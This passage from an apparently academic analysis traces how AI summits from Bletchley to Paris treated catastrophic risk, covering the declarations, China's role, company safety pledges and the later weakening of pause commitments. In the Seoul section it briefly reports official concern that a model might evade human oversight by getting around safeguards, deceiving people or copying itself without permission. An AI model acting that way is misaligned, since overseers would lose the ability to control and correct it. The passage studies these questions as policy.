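Harris was using "existential" in a new sense. The extinction statement concerned the survival of the human species, while her examples concerned threats to one person's health, liberty or safety, or to a political system. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her broader use of "existential" is a fair way to insist that present harms count, but it makes the word less useful for setting priorities, because a ministry with limited staff still has to choose between testing models for help with bioweapons and checking the software that insurers use. As part of a broad programme, she announced a US AI Safety Institute, told companies that voluntary promises were only a first step, and asked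 Congress for legislation that would not stifle innovation.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and heard three positions in the discussions. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he describes them as follows:

- The people whom some in the industry mockingly call "doomers" believe that AI more intelligent than humans could bring risks up to and including extinction. Russell made this case before the summit.
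- Optimists see great benefits and relatively mild dangers. At Bletchley, Meta's representatives argued this most forcefully, among them its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.
- Securo-pragmatists, Martin's name for his own group, expect a series of separate problems, from disinformation to bioweapons, that governments can manage with different tools.

Martin thought the disagreement was about how much effort to put into watching for existential risk. He said even the wildest optimist would accept that it should be watched for. He recalled that governments had once feared a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single devastating attack on computer networks, and had given too little attention to the flawed software that let criminals steal data every day. He worried that the same would happen with AI.

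The comparison is a useful warning about how officials divide their time, but it is weak evidence about AI itself, because the failure of one feared catastrophe to arrive doesn't show whether another will. Work on one kind of harm also doesn't always take resources from another. According to the chair's summary, participants disagreed about priorities but noted that governments could address frontier risks and existing harms together. The remit of Britain's new institute covered both, though that doesn't mean it had enough people for the work.

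Other critics thought governments had said either too much or too little about extreme risk. Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, objected that so many governments, above all the American one, had legitimized such claims. *On the UK Summit*, an essay by a writer much more worried about extinction, welcomed the summit overall but complained that the declaration "neglected existential risk" and that Sunak had softened his language. Both were reacting to the same sentence about catastrophic harm, and each was right about part of it, because governments had endorsed a grave warning but not one about human survival.

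*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, later defended Bletchley's narrow agenda. It argued that bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 had already been discussing AI's social effects and the sharing of its benefits for years, so a meeting on advanced capabilities and extreme risks complemented their work. This is a good defence of the topic, but it does not answer the complaint about the guest list.

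### What China's endorsement was worth

Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, criticised him for inviting China. He replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading powers. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, shared a stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and both governments signed the declaration.

China described the risks almost as strongly as Britain did. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the Chinese delegation linked the governance of AI to the fate of all humanity. This may mean less than it seems to, because the delegation used similar language about a "shared future" to promote China's other diplomatic initiatives. Still, *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the signatories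 saw AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. That claim was stronger than the declaration's wording, and a government that wanted to play down the warning would probably not have welcomed it.

The delegation also promoted China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which the government had launched two weeks earlier, and called for developing countries to have more say. CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, quotes Wu as saying that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI". On 17 October the United States had tightened its restrictions on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Bill Drexel, a defence analyst, said in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) that Wu's remark alluded to these controls.

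China did not join the testing plan on the second day, and the British and Chinese governments gave different impressions of whether it was in the room. According to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the Chinese ministry said that Wu was present, but Britain did not list him among the "like-minded" participants and he was not in the group photograph. *China took part in leaders AI meeting (2023)*, another version of the story, quotes Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, as suggesting that some sessions might not be appropriate for China to join. The ministry would not explain why China had stayed out of the agreement. China may have refused to let outsiders test Chinese models, or Britain and its allies may never have wanted it in the group.

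Analysts disagreed about how much the signature meant. Drexel thought that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together had missed "the forest for the trees", because Washington had declared something close to economic war on China over AI. He also suggested that Beijing might be taking part in safety talks to buy time for its own developers. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, was more hopeful, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without being on good terms.

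Trager's example shows that rivals can cooperate, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, created legal obligations. China gave up very little by signing the declaration, but it showed that it would publicly accept, alongside the United States, that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. A week before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, had also joined other academics in calling for tighter regulation, a sign of real concern in the country. But neither government put the common danger ahead of its competition with the other, which in Nathan Sears's account is the condition for protecting humanity as a whole. The United States kept its chip controls, and China stayed out of the group that would test models.

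### Was it a securitizing move?

The five questions from the previous section give different answers for the three texts that carried extreme risk to the summit.

| | Extinction statement, May | Sunak's speech, October | Bletchley Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection? | The human species | The British public and, in the extreme case, humanity | People in general; no reference to humanity's survival |
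| From what? | AI, with no explanation of how | Terrorists, criminals and, least likely, AI beyond human control | Everyday harms, then misuse and loss of control of frontier models |
| Who accepted it? | More than 350 signatories; Sunak with reservations | Governments accepted a weaker version a week later | 28 countries and the EU |
| What measures? | A "global priority" | A testing institute, a summit and a scientific panel | Research, national policies and another meeting |
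| Outside normal politics? | Not specified | No | No |

The best case for calling Bletchley a securitizing move starts with what Sunak and his government said and did. Sunak told the country, citing leading experts, that AI might cause human extinction. He then gathered governments and companies to discuss it and got them to agree that it could do catastrophic harm. Diplomats often soften the language of a warning while accepting its substance, and "catastrophic" is about as strong a word as 28 countries were likely to sign. The British government also changed its behaviour and gave the danger as its reason, which satisfies Rita Floyd's test. It created a public body to examine commercial products before their release, and companies cooperated although they had no legal duty to show their products to anyone.

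A government could endorse the declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm without believing that AI threatened the species. A cyber-attack that cut off a country's electricity for a month, for example, would be catastrophic, but humanity would survive it. Frank quotes a summit readout in which participants described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and agreed that they "do not present an existential risk". The new measures were also ordinary. Medicines regulators in many countries examine products before they go on sale and can legally refuse them, a power that Britain's AI Safety Institute lacked. Sunak had advised against both alarm and hurried laws, and the governments postponed almost everything that would have restricted companies.

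The case against is stronger for the declaration. Its signatories described conditions that might lead to harm and responded with study, testing and gradual policy, which is riskification. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar division in 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. The technical organisations tended to present AI as a threat to humanity, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before Bletchley, mainly used the language of risk and regulation. The study did not cover the summit, but the extinction statement and the declaration differ in much the same way.

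Sunak's speech is hard to classify. He repeated a claim about human extinction as a reason for government action, which counts as a securitizing move on a loose definition. A stricter reader would object that he asked for no exceptional powers and spent his next few sentences reassuring people. The speech is best described as a weak securitizing move that Sunak himself turned into a programme of risk management. The other governments agreed to the programme without repeating the claim about extinction.

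## Severe risks under a broader title at Seoul

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm, but they did not say which dangers were the worst or what anyone would do if a model posed one. They began to answer both questions at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, although the agenda was broader and the title no longer mentioned safety. The leaders' declaration was vague about extreme risks, but a ministerial statement and a set of company pledges were more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley.

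### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The hosts planned the wider agenda in advance. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* promised more work on the most advanced models, along with talks on innovation and on sharing AI's benefits equally. Before the summit, Yoon and Sunak published a joint article about "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In their declaration, the leaders listed safety first and called the three "interrelated goals".

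In the rest of the declaration, as published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders support linguistic and gender diversity, environmentally sustainable technology and the UN's development goals. They promise to address a "broad range of risks" but do not name a severe one. The words "catastrophic" and "severe" do not appear, and there is no mention of weapons or loss of control. Anyone who read only this text would think that extreme risk had almost disappeared from the agenda in six months.

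The annex on safety research was more practical. In it, the leaders called safety "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which made it sound more like a condition for progress than a defence against disaster. They listed work their AI safety institutes could share, including tests, data sets, incident reports and information about what particular models can do. They also wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible. If the British and Japanese institutes test whether the same model can help make bioweapons but use different questions and scoring, neither can easily check the other's result.

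Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the ten governments and the EU had agreed to launch an international network of institutes. The leaders wrote only of a "shared ambition" to develop one. Still, plans soon followed for a San Francisco meeting later that year, and South Korea promised to set up its own institute. The network and some of its members have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

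### Two severe risks in the ministerial statement

The ministers met on the second day. They opened the safety part of their statement with the "full spectrum of AI risks", much as Kamala Harris had in London, and then described two dangers in detail.

One severe risk was that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors", such as terrorists, with chemical or biological weapons. The ministers included every stage from development to use, as well as the means of delivery. They linked this to the treaties that ban these weapons and to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Governments could therefore treat AI as a new problem for existing law to address.

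The other risk was that a model might "evade human oversight". At Bletchley, governments had referred only to "unintended issues of control". The ministers at Seoul described how control might fail: a model could get around its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without human permission. They referred to a model's "capability or propensity" to do this, so testers would have to check both whether it could and whether it tended to. The ministers wanted more evidence about systems that act with little supervision, but they already accepted the need to prevent misuse and misalignment.

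The ministers at Seoul left out cyber-attacks, which the Bletchley signatories had named alongside biotechnology as a leading concern. The two dangers the ministers named were examples, so they had not ruled out others, but the omission looks odd in hindsight. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them without human guidance.

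The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They accepted a growing role in promoting credible outside tests of models that could pose severe risks. They expected the final version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report before Paris.

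### What the companies promised

The company pledges went further because they covered what to do after a model reached a threshold. Three of the sixteen companies already had policies of this kind. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the pledges drew on frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies agreed to take four main steps:

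1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, how people might use or misuse it, and how well its safeguards work.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Companies should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples and monitor how close each model is to them.
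3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. A company may continue only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

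The companies also promised to keep improving their methods, give staff clear responsibilities and enough resources, and publish information about how they were carrying out the pledges. If their approach changed, they would publicly explain why.

Anthropic's policy shows how the steps can work in practice. METR quotes one of its thresholds as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic released the model with stronger protections against theft and against attempts to bypass its safeguards. If Anthropic had judged that no protections would be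 enough, the fourth step would have required it to withhold the model.

The pledge not to develop a dangerous model came closer to an exceptional measure than anything else at the first two summits, but it was a voluntary promise about a company's own product. Each company chose its thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judged whether a model had crossed them. It only had to explain what part outsiders played in the process, "if at all". Bengio welcomed the pledges, but Tech Monitor quoted him as saying that regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

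### China's absence and Zhipu's signature

| Text | Who endorsed it | Chinese participation | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration and annex | Ten countries and the EU | None | None named; cooperation on safety research |
| Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | None | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight; plan for shared thresholds |
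| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Zhipu.ai at Seoul; MiniMax and 01.AI later | Company thresholds; no development or deployment if safeguards fail |

China's absence from the leaders' declaration was not a great change, since it had not joined the same small group's testing plan at Bletchley. Its absence from the ministerial statement matters more, because most signatories of the Bletchley Declaration endorsed that statement, although Brazil did not. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China declined to sign at Seoul but did not rule out taking part in future, and that it signed the Paris statement nine months later.

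China appears to have been willing to discuss similar dangers, but largely through its own institutions. Zhang and colleagues describe a draft AI safety framework that a Chinese standards committee released in September 2024, four months after Seoul, and updated a year later. The framework lists the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control among the risks of AI. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had joined the Seoul pledges.

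Zhipu's signature achieved less than it seemed to at the time. It committed a Chinese developer to the same written promises as OpenAI and Google, which no government text at Seoul had done. But neither Zhipu nor the two Chinese companies that joined later had published the promised framework when Zhang and colleagues checked.

### What arrived by Paris and what remained in 2026

In September 2024, only four companies had published safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several more appeared as the deadline approached. An edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that seems to date from early 2025, when xAI's framework was still a draft, lists eleven. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other came from Magic, a start-up. Of the other six signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published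 a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none.

The British government added more companies to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened (MLex, 2025). This made the pledges look more popular just as the deadline was about to pass. By December, only NVIDIA had produced another framework, so 8 of the 20 signatories still had not kept their promise.

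The governments' record was also mixed. Bengio's group published its full report in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the summit's statement did not include the thresholds ministers had hoped to propose.

The frameworks varied a lot. METR found that nine of the twelve published by December 2025 set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, were harsher. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause instead of saying when they would pause. Plans to deal with a loss of control scored lower, with a median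 of 6 per cent.

Low scores are to be expected when a young field is measured against industries with decades of practice, and a published policy may not reflect what a company does internally. A better test is whether the companies kept their promises as their models improved. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped its commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

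In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. It explained the change at length, as the Seoul pledges required, arguing that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. The argument is serious, but the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain. That promise had no exception for competition.

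The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had not published frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risk, and some of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That complaint may be fair with respect to Mistral's grade, but the pledge to publish a framework made no exception for open models.

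Some governments have started to put the idea behind the pledges into law. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show they meet their legal duties by following a code that includes such frameworks.

### Dilution or routine

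Governments may have begun to lose interest in catastrophic risk at Seoul. The word "catastrophic" disappeared from all the main texts, months before Paris. Safety shared the title with two other goals, and the leaders left the worst dangers to their ministers and to companies. Someone who reads only the titles and leaders' declarations will see a steady decline in concern about catastrophe from Bletchley to Paris.

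The other texts from Seoul suggest that the wider agenda did not weaken the response to extreme risk. All ten countries whose leaders signed the broad declaration also endorsed the ministerial statement a day later, so the declaration's vague wording does not show that their governments had stopped worrying about such risks. The companies also promised more than they had at Bletchley, where they agreed only to support independent testing. At Seoul, they promised to set limits and hold back models that exceeded them.

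What governments and companies were doing at Seoul can be described as riskification, in which an alarming possibility becomes regular work, with tests, thresholds and published plans. Riskification does not need dramatic language, because an official can do more with a list of dangerous abilities to test for than with a warning that harm might be catastrophic.

The routine was also flawed, because it let companies weaken their promises one revision at a time. But most of the retreat from promises to pause came after Paris, and Anthropic attributed its own decision to the difficulty of acting alone, which would have existed whatever the Seoul summit was called. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating the company's own framework, but companies still have considerable freedom over what their frameworks promise.

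## Action, inclusion and investment at Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. A scientific report on AI risks and a set of company safety frameworks were due in time for it. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, far more than at Bletchley. The organisers focused mostly on access, energy, jobs and investment. Severe risks remained on the programme, but the participants hardly mentioned them in their joint statement.

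### Five work tracks

Preparations took almost a year. According to the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups met regularly from summer 2024. They formed five groups, each with its own envoy:

- Public interest AI: the organisers feared that a few companies would control the technology and that other countries would lose some of their independence. They also thought that scattered projects and scarce data were holding back useful work, for example on cancer.
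- The future of work: this group planned a network of observatories to follow AI's effects on jobs, and tools to prevent discrimination against women in recruitment.
- Innovation and culture: France wanted organisations to adopt AI faster, but also wanted AI companies to respect copyright.
- Trust in AI: this group covered safety, cyber security and the manipulation of information.
- Global governance: the organisers counted seven countries that took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none.

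Only the group on trust dealt mainly with safety, whereas four of the five objectives at Bletchley had concerned risks or research to reduce them. The group's plans were more ambitious than the final statement suggests. The organisers promised results on "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use, and a review of the companies' voluntary commitments. They also planned an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and cyber-security specialists would work through simulated crises. But according to CSIS, none of the companies that had published safety frameworks presented them at the summit, and they instead used their time on stage to talk about innovation and new products.

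The organisers presented all this as a continuation of Bletchley. They said AI needed three public goods, which they called science, solutions and standards. In their account, Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus, and Paris would add technical tools that anyone could use and common safety standards. They called safety a "prerequisite" for the main goal, AI in the public interest. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) repeats the summit's three official aims. One uses the word "safe" to describe the AI that more people should be able to use, and the other two are greener AI and more inclusive governance.

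The most concrete result was a platform to support public interest AI, which techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* identifies as Current AI. A footnote in the French presidency's copy of the statement names nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. They wanted it to fund shared data, open tools, computing power and training. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted a medical chatbot in Swahili, it might start from shared recordings and an open model instead of buying a service from an American company.

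### The statement, paragraph by paragraph

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement, which has six paragraphs. In the first, the participants promise to advance the public interest and reduce digital divides by speeding up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They repeat the three principles of science, solutions and standards, and say that solutions should focus on open AI models. Participants at Bletchley had disagreed about such models, but the Paris statement's only condition is that the models comply with each country's rules.

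The Paris statement mentions urgency only once, in its second paragraph, where participants stress the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" between countries and to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI.

In the third paragraph they acknowledge work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD and several other bodies, and then set six priorities:

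1. Make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
3. Help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration.
4. Encourage uses of AI that are good for workers and for sustainable growth.
5. Make AI sustainable for people and the planet.
6. Strengthen international cooperation on governance.

The statement then lists three measures: the public interest platform, the job observatories and a discussion of AI and energy, which the participants describe as the first at any of the summits. They say this discussion led them to share knowledge that could encourage investment in sustainable systems, and they welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In the press kit, the French government called the sector's energy use "untenable", cited forecasts of a tenfold increase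 between 2023 and 2026, and asked for commitments to use low-carbon power. The participants made no such commitments, so the statement was weaker than the programme on energy as well as on extreme risk.

The fourth paragraph, on governance, puts safety first in a long list of questions for "a global reflection", ahead of development, human rights, gender equality, consumer protection and intellectual property. The participants also renew their support for a global dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN.

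The fifth paragraph of the Paris statement is the only one about safety, and it is three sentences long. The participants say that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", such as a faked recording of a candidate on the eve of an election, and to continue work on transparency. They do not mention biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

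In the last paragraph, the participants look forward to four other international meetings, including one in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on ethics. None of the four belongs to the series that began at Bletchley.

The Paris statement neither repeats nor contradicts the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm. The participants at Paris praised the Bletchley summit, so a government could sign the statement and still believe the warning. The only risk the participants promised to work on was one that the Bletchley signatories had mentioned in passing.

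### What the word counts show

The table compares the Bletchley Declaration, the leaders' declaration from Seoul and the Paris statement. It covers only the main text, not titles, footnotes, annexes or lists of signatories. Plurals and hyphenated forms are included, so "risk-based" counts as "risk", but related words such as "safe", "innovative" and "inclusivity" are not.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
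|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,140 | 680 | 790 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| risk | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| safety | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| innovation | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| inclusive | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| sustainable | 3 | 3 | 5 or 6 |

The last figure depends on which copy of the text is used. The French presidency's copy abbreviates the Sustainable Development Goals to "SDGs", while the Canadian Prime Minister's copy spells out the name, as do the two earlier texts. Six is therefore the fairer number for comparison.

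The word "risk" changed most clearly, falling from about 16 uses per thousand words at Bletchley to 6 at Seoul and just over 1 at Paris. The loss of "frontier" matters more than the loss of "catastrophic", which governments had used only once. Without "frontier", the participants at Paris no longer singled out the most advanced models as a separate problem. "Safety" was slightly more frequent per word at Seoul than at Bletchley, and became much rarer only at Paris.

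Although the Paris statement has "inclusive" in its title, the word occurs about five times per thousand words in both the Bletchley declaration and the Paris statement. Governments used it differently at the two summits. At Bletchley they wanted an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, among other things. At Paris, inclusion was mostly about who could use AI and have a say in its governance.

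This is one of several limits of the counts. A text can describe a harm without calling it a risk, as the participants at Paris did when they wrote about inequality and market concentration. One of the four uses of "safety" at Paris is part of the Bletchley summit's name. The results also depend on the choice of text. The ministers at Seoul named specific dangers, so their statement would give a different picture from their leaders' declaration.

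The counts also cannot show why a word is missing, whether a government had stopped believing in a danger, or whether it had cut funding for the people studying it.

### Public benefit and national advantage

The Paris summit promoted two kinds of opportunity. Its statement mostly concerned public benefit and inclusion, while the speeches and investment announcements were more about competition between countries. Commentators often describe Paris as a move from safety to opportunity, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

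Macron (2025) closed the first day with a speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, in which he announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign sources, much of it for data centres. He told investors that France had 35 sites ready and plenty of low-carbon nuclear electricity, and contrasted Donald Trump's slogan, "drill, baby, drill", with his own for France, "plug, baby, plug". He promised to speed up permits by copying the restoration of Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline, simpler procedures and one person in charge. He also urged European companies to buy European AI. He did not mention safety or risk, and left regulation and the public interest for the leaders to discuss the next day.

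Silicon UK's *Macron Shares Deepfakes As AI Summit Begins* reports that €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates was to go towards a one-gigawatt data centre, and that Macron compared the French total with Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so the two figures are similar per head. But both were promises of future private spending, and Macron had good reason to present his favourably.

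Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had a similar message for Europe as a whole. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she began by calling the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety". She then spoke mostly about Europe's place in "the global race for AI", where she said leadership was "still up for grabs". She welcomed a pledge of €150 billion from businesses and investors and added €50 billion through a new programme, InvestAI. She defended the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, as a single set of safety rules that would give people confidence, but promised to cut red tape.

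In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres complained that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

The two themes overlap because France and many developing countries both worried about depending on a few American companies, but each theme has a different test of success. If an American company builds a data centre near Paris instead of in Texas, France gains jobs and tax revenue, but a clinic in Rwanda may be no better off. If the public interest platform produces a good free model for African languages, the clinic benefits even if no French company earns anything from it.

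Macron and von der Leyen treated slow procedures and complicated rules as the main obstacle, which makes their speeches clear examples of opportunity framing. In the statement, the participants instead blamed inequality and concentration. A government could fix those problems and still test every frontier model before release, so the competitive half of the summit put more pressure on safety policy than the inclusive half did. US Vice-President JD Vance, who warned Europe against heavy regulation, could also endorse the competitive half more easily.

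### The scientific report that the statement left out

A week before the Paris summit, Yoshua Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report, the assessment planned at Bletchley. According to Anthropic, nearly 100 experts contributed, and they found that general-purpose AI could meaningfully contribute to catastrophic misuse or to people losing control of it. Anthropic had an interest in choosing passages that supported its own argument, but these were also the two dangers that governments at Bletchley most wanted scientists to study.

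The participants at Paris did not mention the report or its findings in their statement. Oddly, they referred only to the UN's planned scientific panel, which did not yet exist, when they had a finished scientific assessment to hand. The programme did begin with a two-day scientific conference, and CSIS describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events, where he discussed the risks of the most powerful models. Researchers and campaigners had a lively debate about loss of control, but well away from the leaders.

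Diplomats had only days to read a long report before they settled the text, which might explain the omission. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member states had all voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February. But one sentence would have been enough to welcome the report, and the diplomats were still making changes. In the Council's draft of 7 February, the paragraph on safety is the same as in the final version, but another paragraph contains a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". By 11 February, a vaguer sentence about discussions in other forums had replaced it.

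One of the summit's own groups produced the mapping after meeting for seven months, with members from 29 countries as well as companies, international organisations and civil society. Its chairs described the project in a separate statement (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). The leaders left this work out of their text, which suggests that they wanted few commitments on any subject. This makes their failure to mention the safety report less pointed, but it is still striking because all the countries at Bletchley had welcomed the plan to write it.

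### Macron's case and the objections

France had serious reasons for changing the agenda. Most countries had no part in the main discussions of AI governance, and for many of them the greatest danger of AI was missing out on its benefits. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, promised in the press kit to "demystify" AI and move "from science fiction to reality". Macron's introduction to the kit mentioned risks to reliable information, rights and access. Another meeting about the extreme dangers of a few companies' models would have looked like a conversation among rich countries to a government with these concerns.

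The French government was also suspicious of how others invoked those dangers. In July 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) summarised a report by an AI commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. The commission largely dismissed extreme risks as hype and suggested that this hype served to justify rules protecting the dominant, mostly American companies. One example was a US requirement for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw it as an attempt to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier.

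The suspicion had some basis, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also favour established companies. But France had its own interests. Mistral, a French start-up that releases open models, was worth about $2 billion, and France had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail while trying to weaken its rules on powerful models. The commission's argument also has no bearing on whether the dangers are real, because if a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so regardless of who profits from the regulation.

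Macron supported some regulation. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* quotes him as saying, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." The AI Act would cover misuse and loss of control in Europe, so he could reasonably think a non-binding summit text added little. That was a good argument for Europeans, but it did not apply to countries without such a law.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In the statement Anthropic published, he predicted that AI systems might have the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in AI, on security risks and on economic disruption. On security, he said governments should make companies disclose how they followed their safety plans, and should help measure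 whether models could assist with cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction, or act dangerously on their own.

Only part of Amodei's objection was about the loss of catastrophic risk from the agenda. His first demand, that democracies should lead, was about competition between countries and would have made it harder to include China. His company sold frontier models and had published a safety policy earlier than its rivals, so stricter rules might have hurt it less than others. But he was asking governments to enforce promises his own company had made, which is hard to attribute to self-interest alone.

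According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute went further and urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Many civil-society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed with Paris because much of its agenda responded to the concerns of other groups. Those groups had written to Rishi Sunak in 2023 to complain that his summit ignored workers and existing harms.

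Others cared less about extreme risk than about the lack of results. Three members of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*) also saw a missed opportunity, but for global governance. *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* ("Billions for AI... and nothing else"), an article in the French newsletter Cafétech, said the statement might be a major step backwards on risk, but added that some people would see it as progress. For instance, an article published by eTrade for all welcomed the end of Bletchley's "risk focus" and the new attention to the public good. Some unimpressed European officials told CSIS they might ask for the summits to stop.

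### Why the emphasis changed

By the time leaders met in Paris, Trump had returned to the White House and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable model that alarmed its American competitors. Both events made AI seem more like a race, but they came too late to explain most of the change in the summit's agenda.

In May 2024, leaders at Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". On 24 July, Pouget wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of frontier AI in favour of openness and innovation. The five working groups began that summer. Trump won the US election in November, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when the programme was almost complete.

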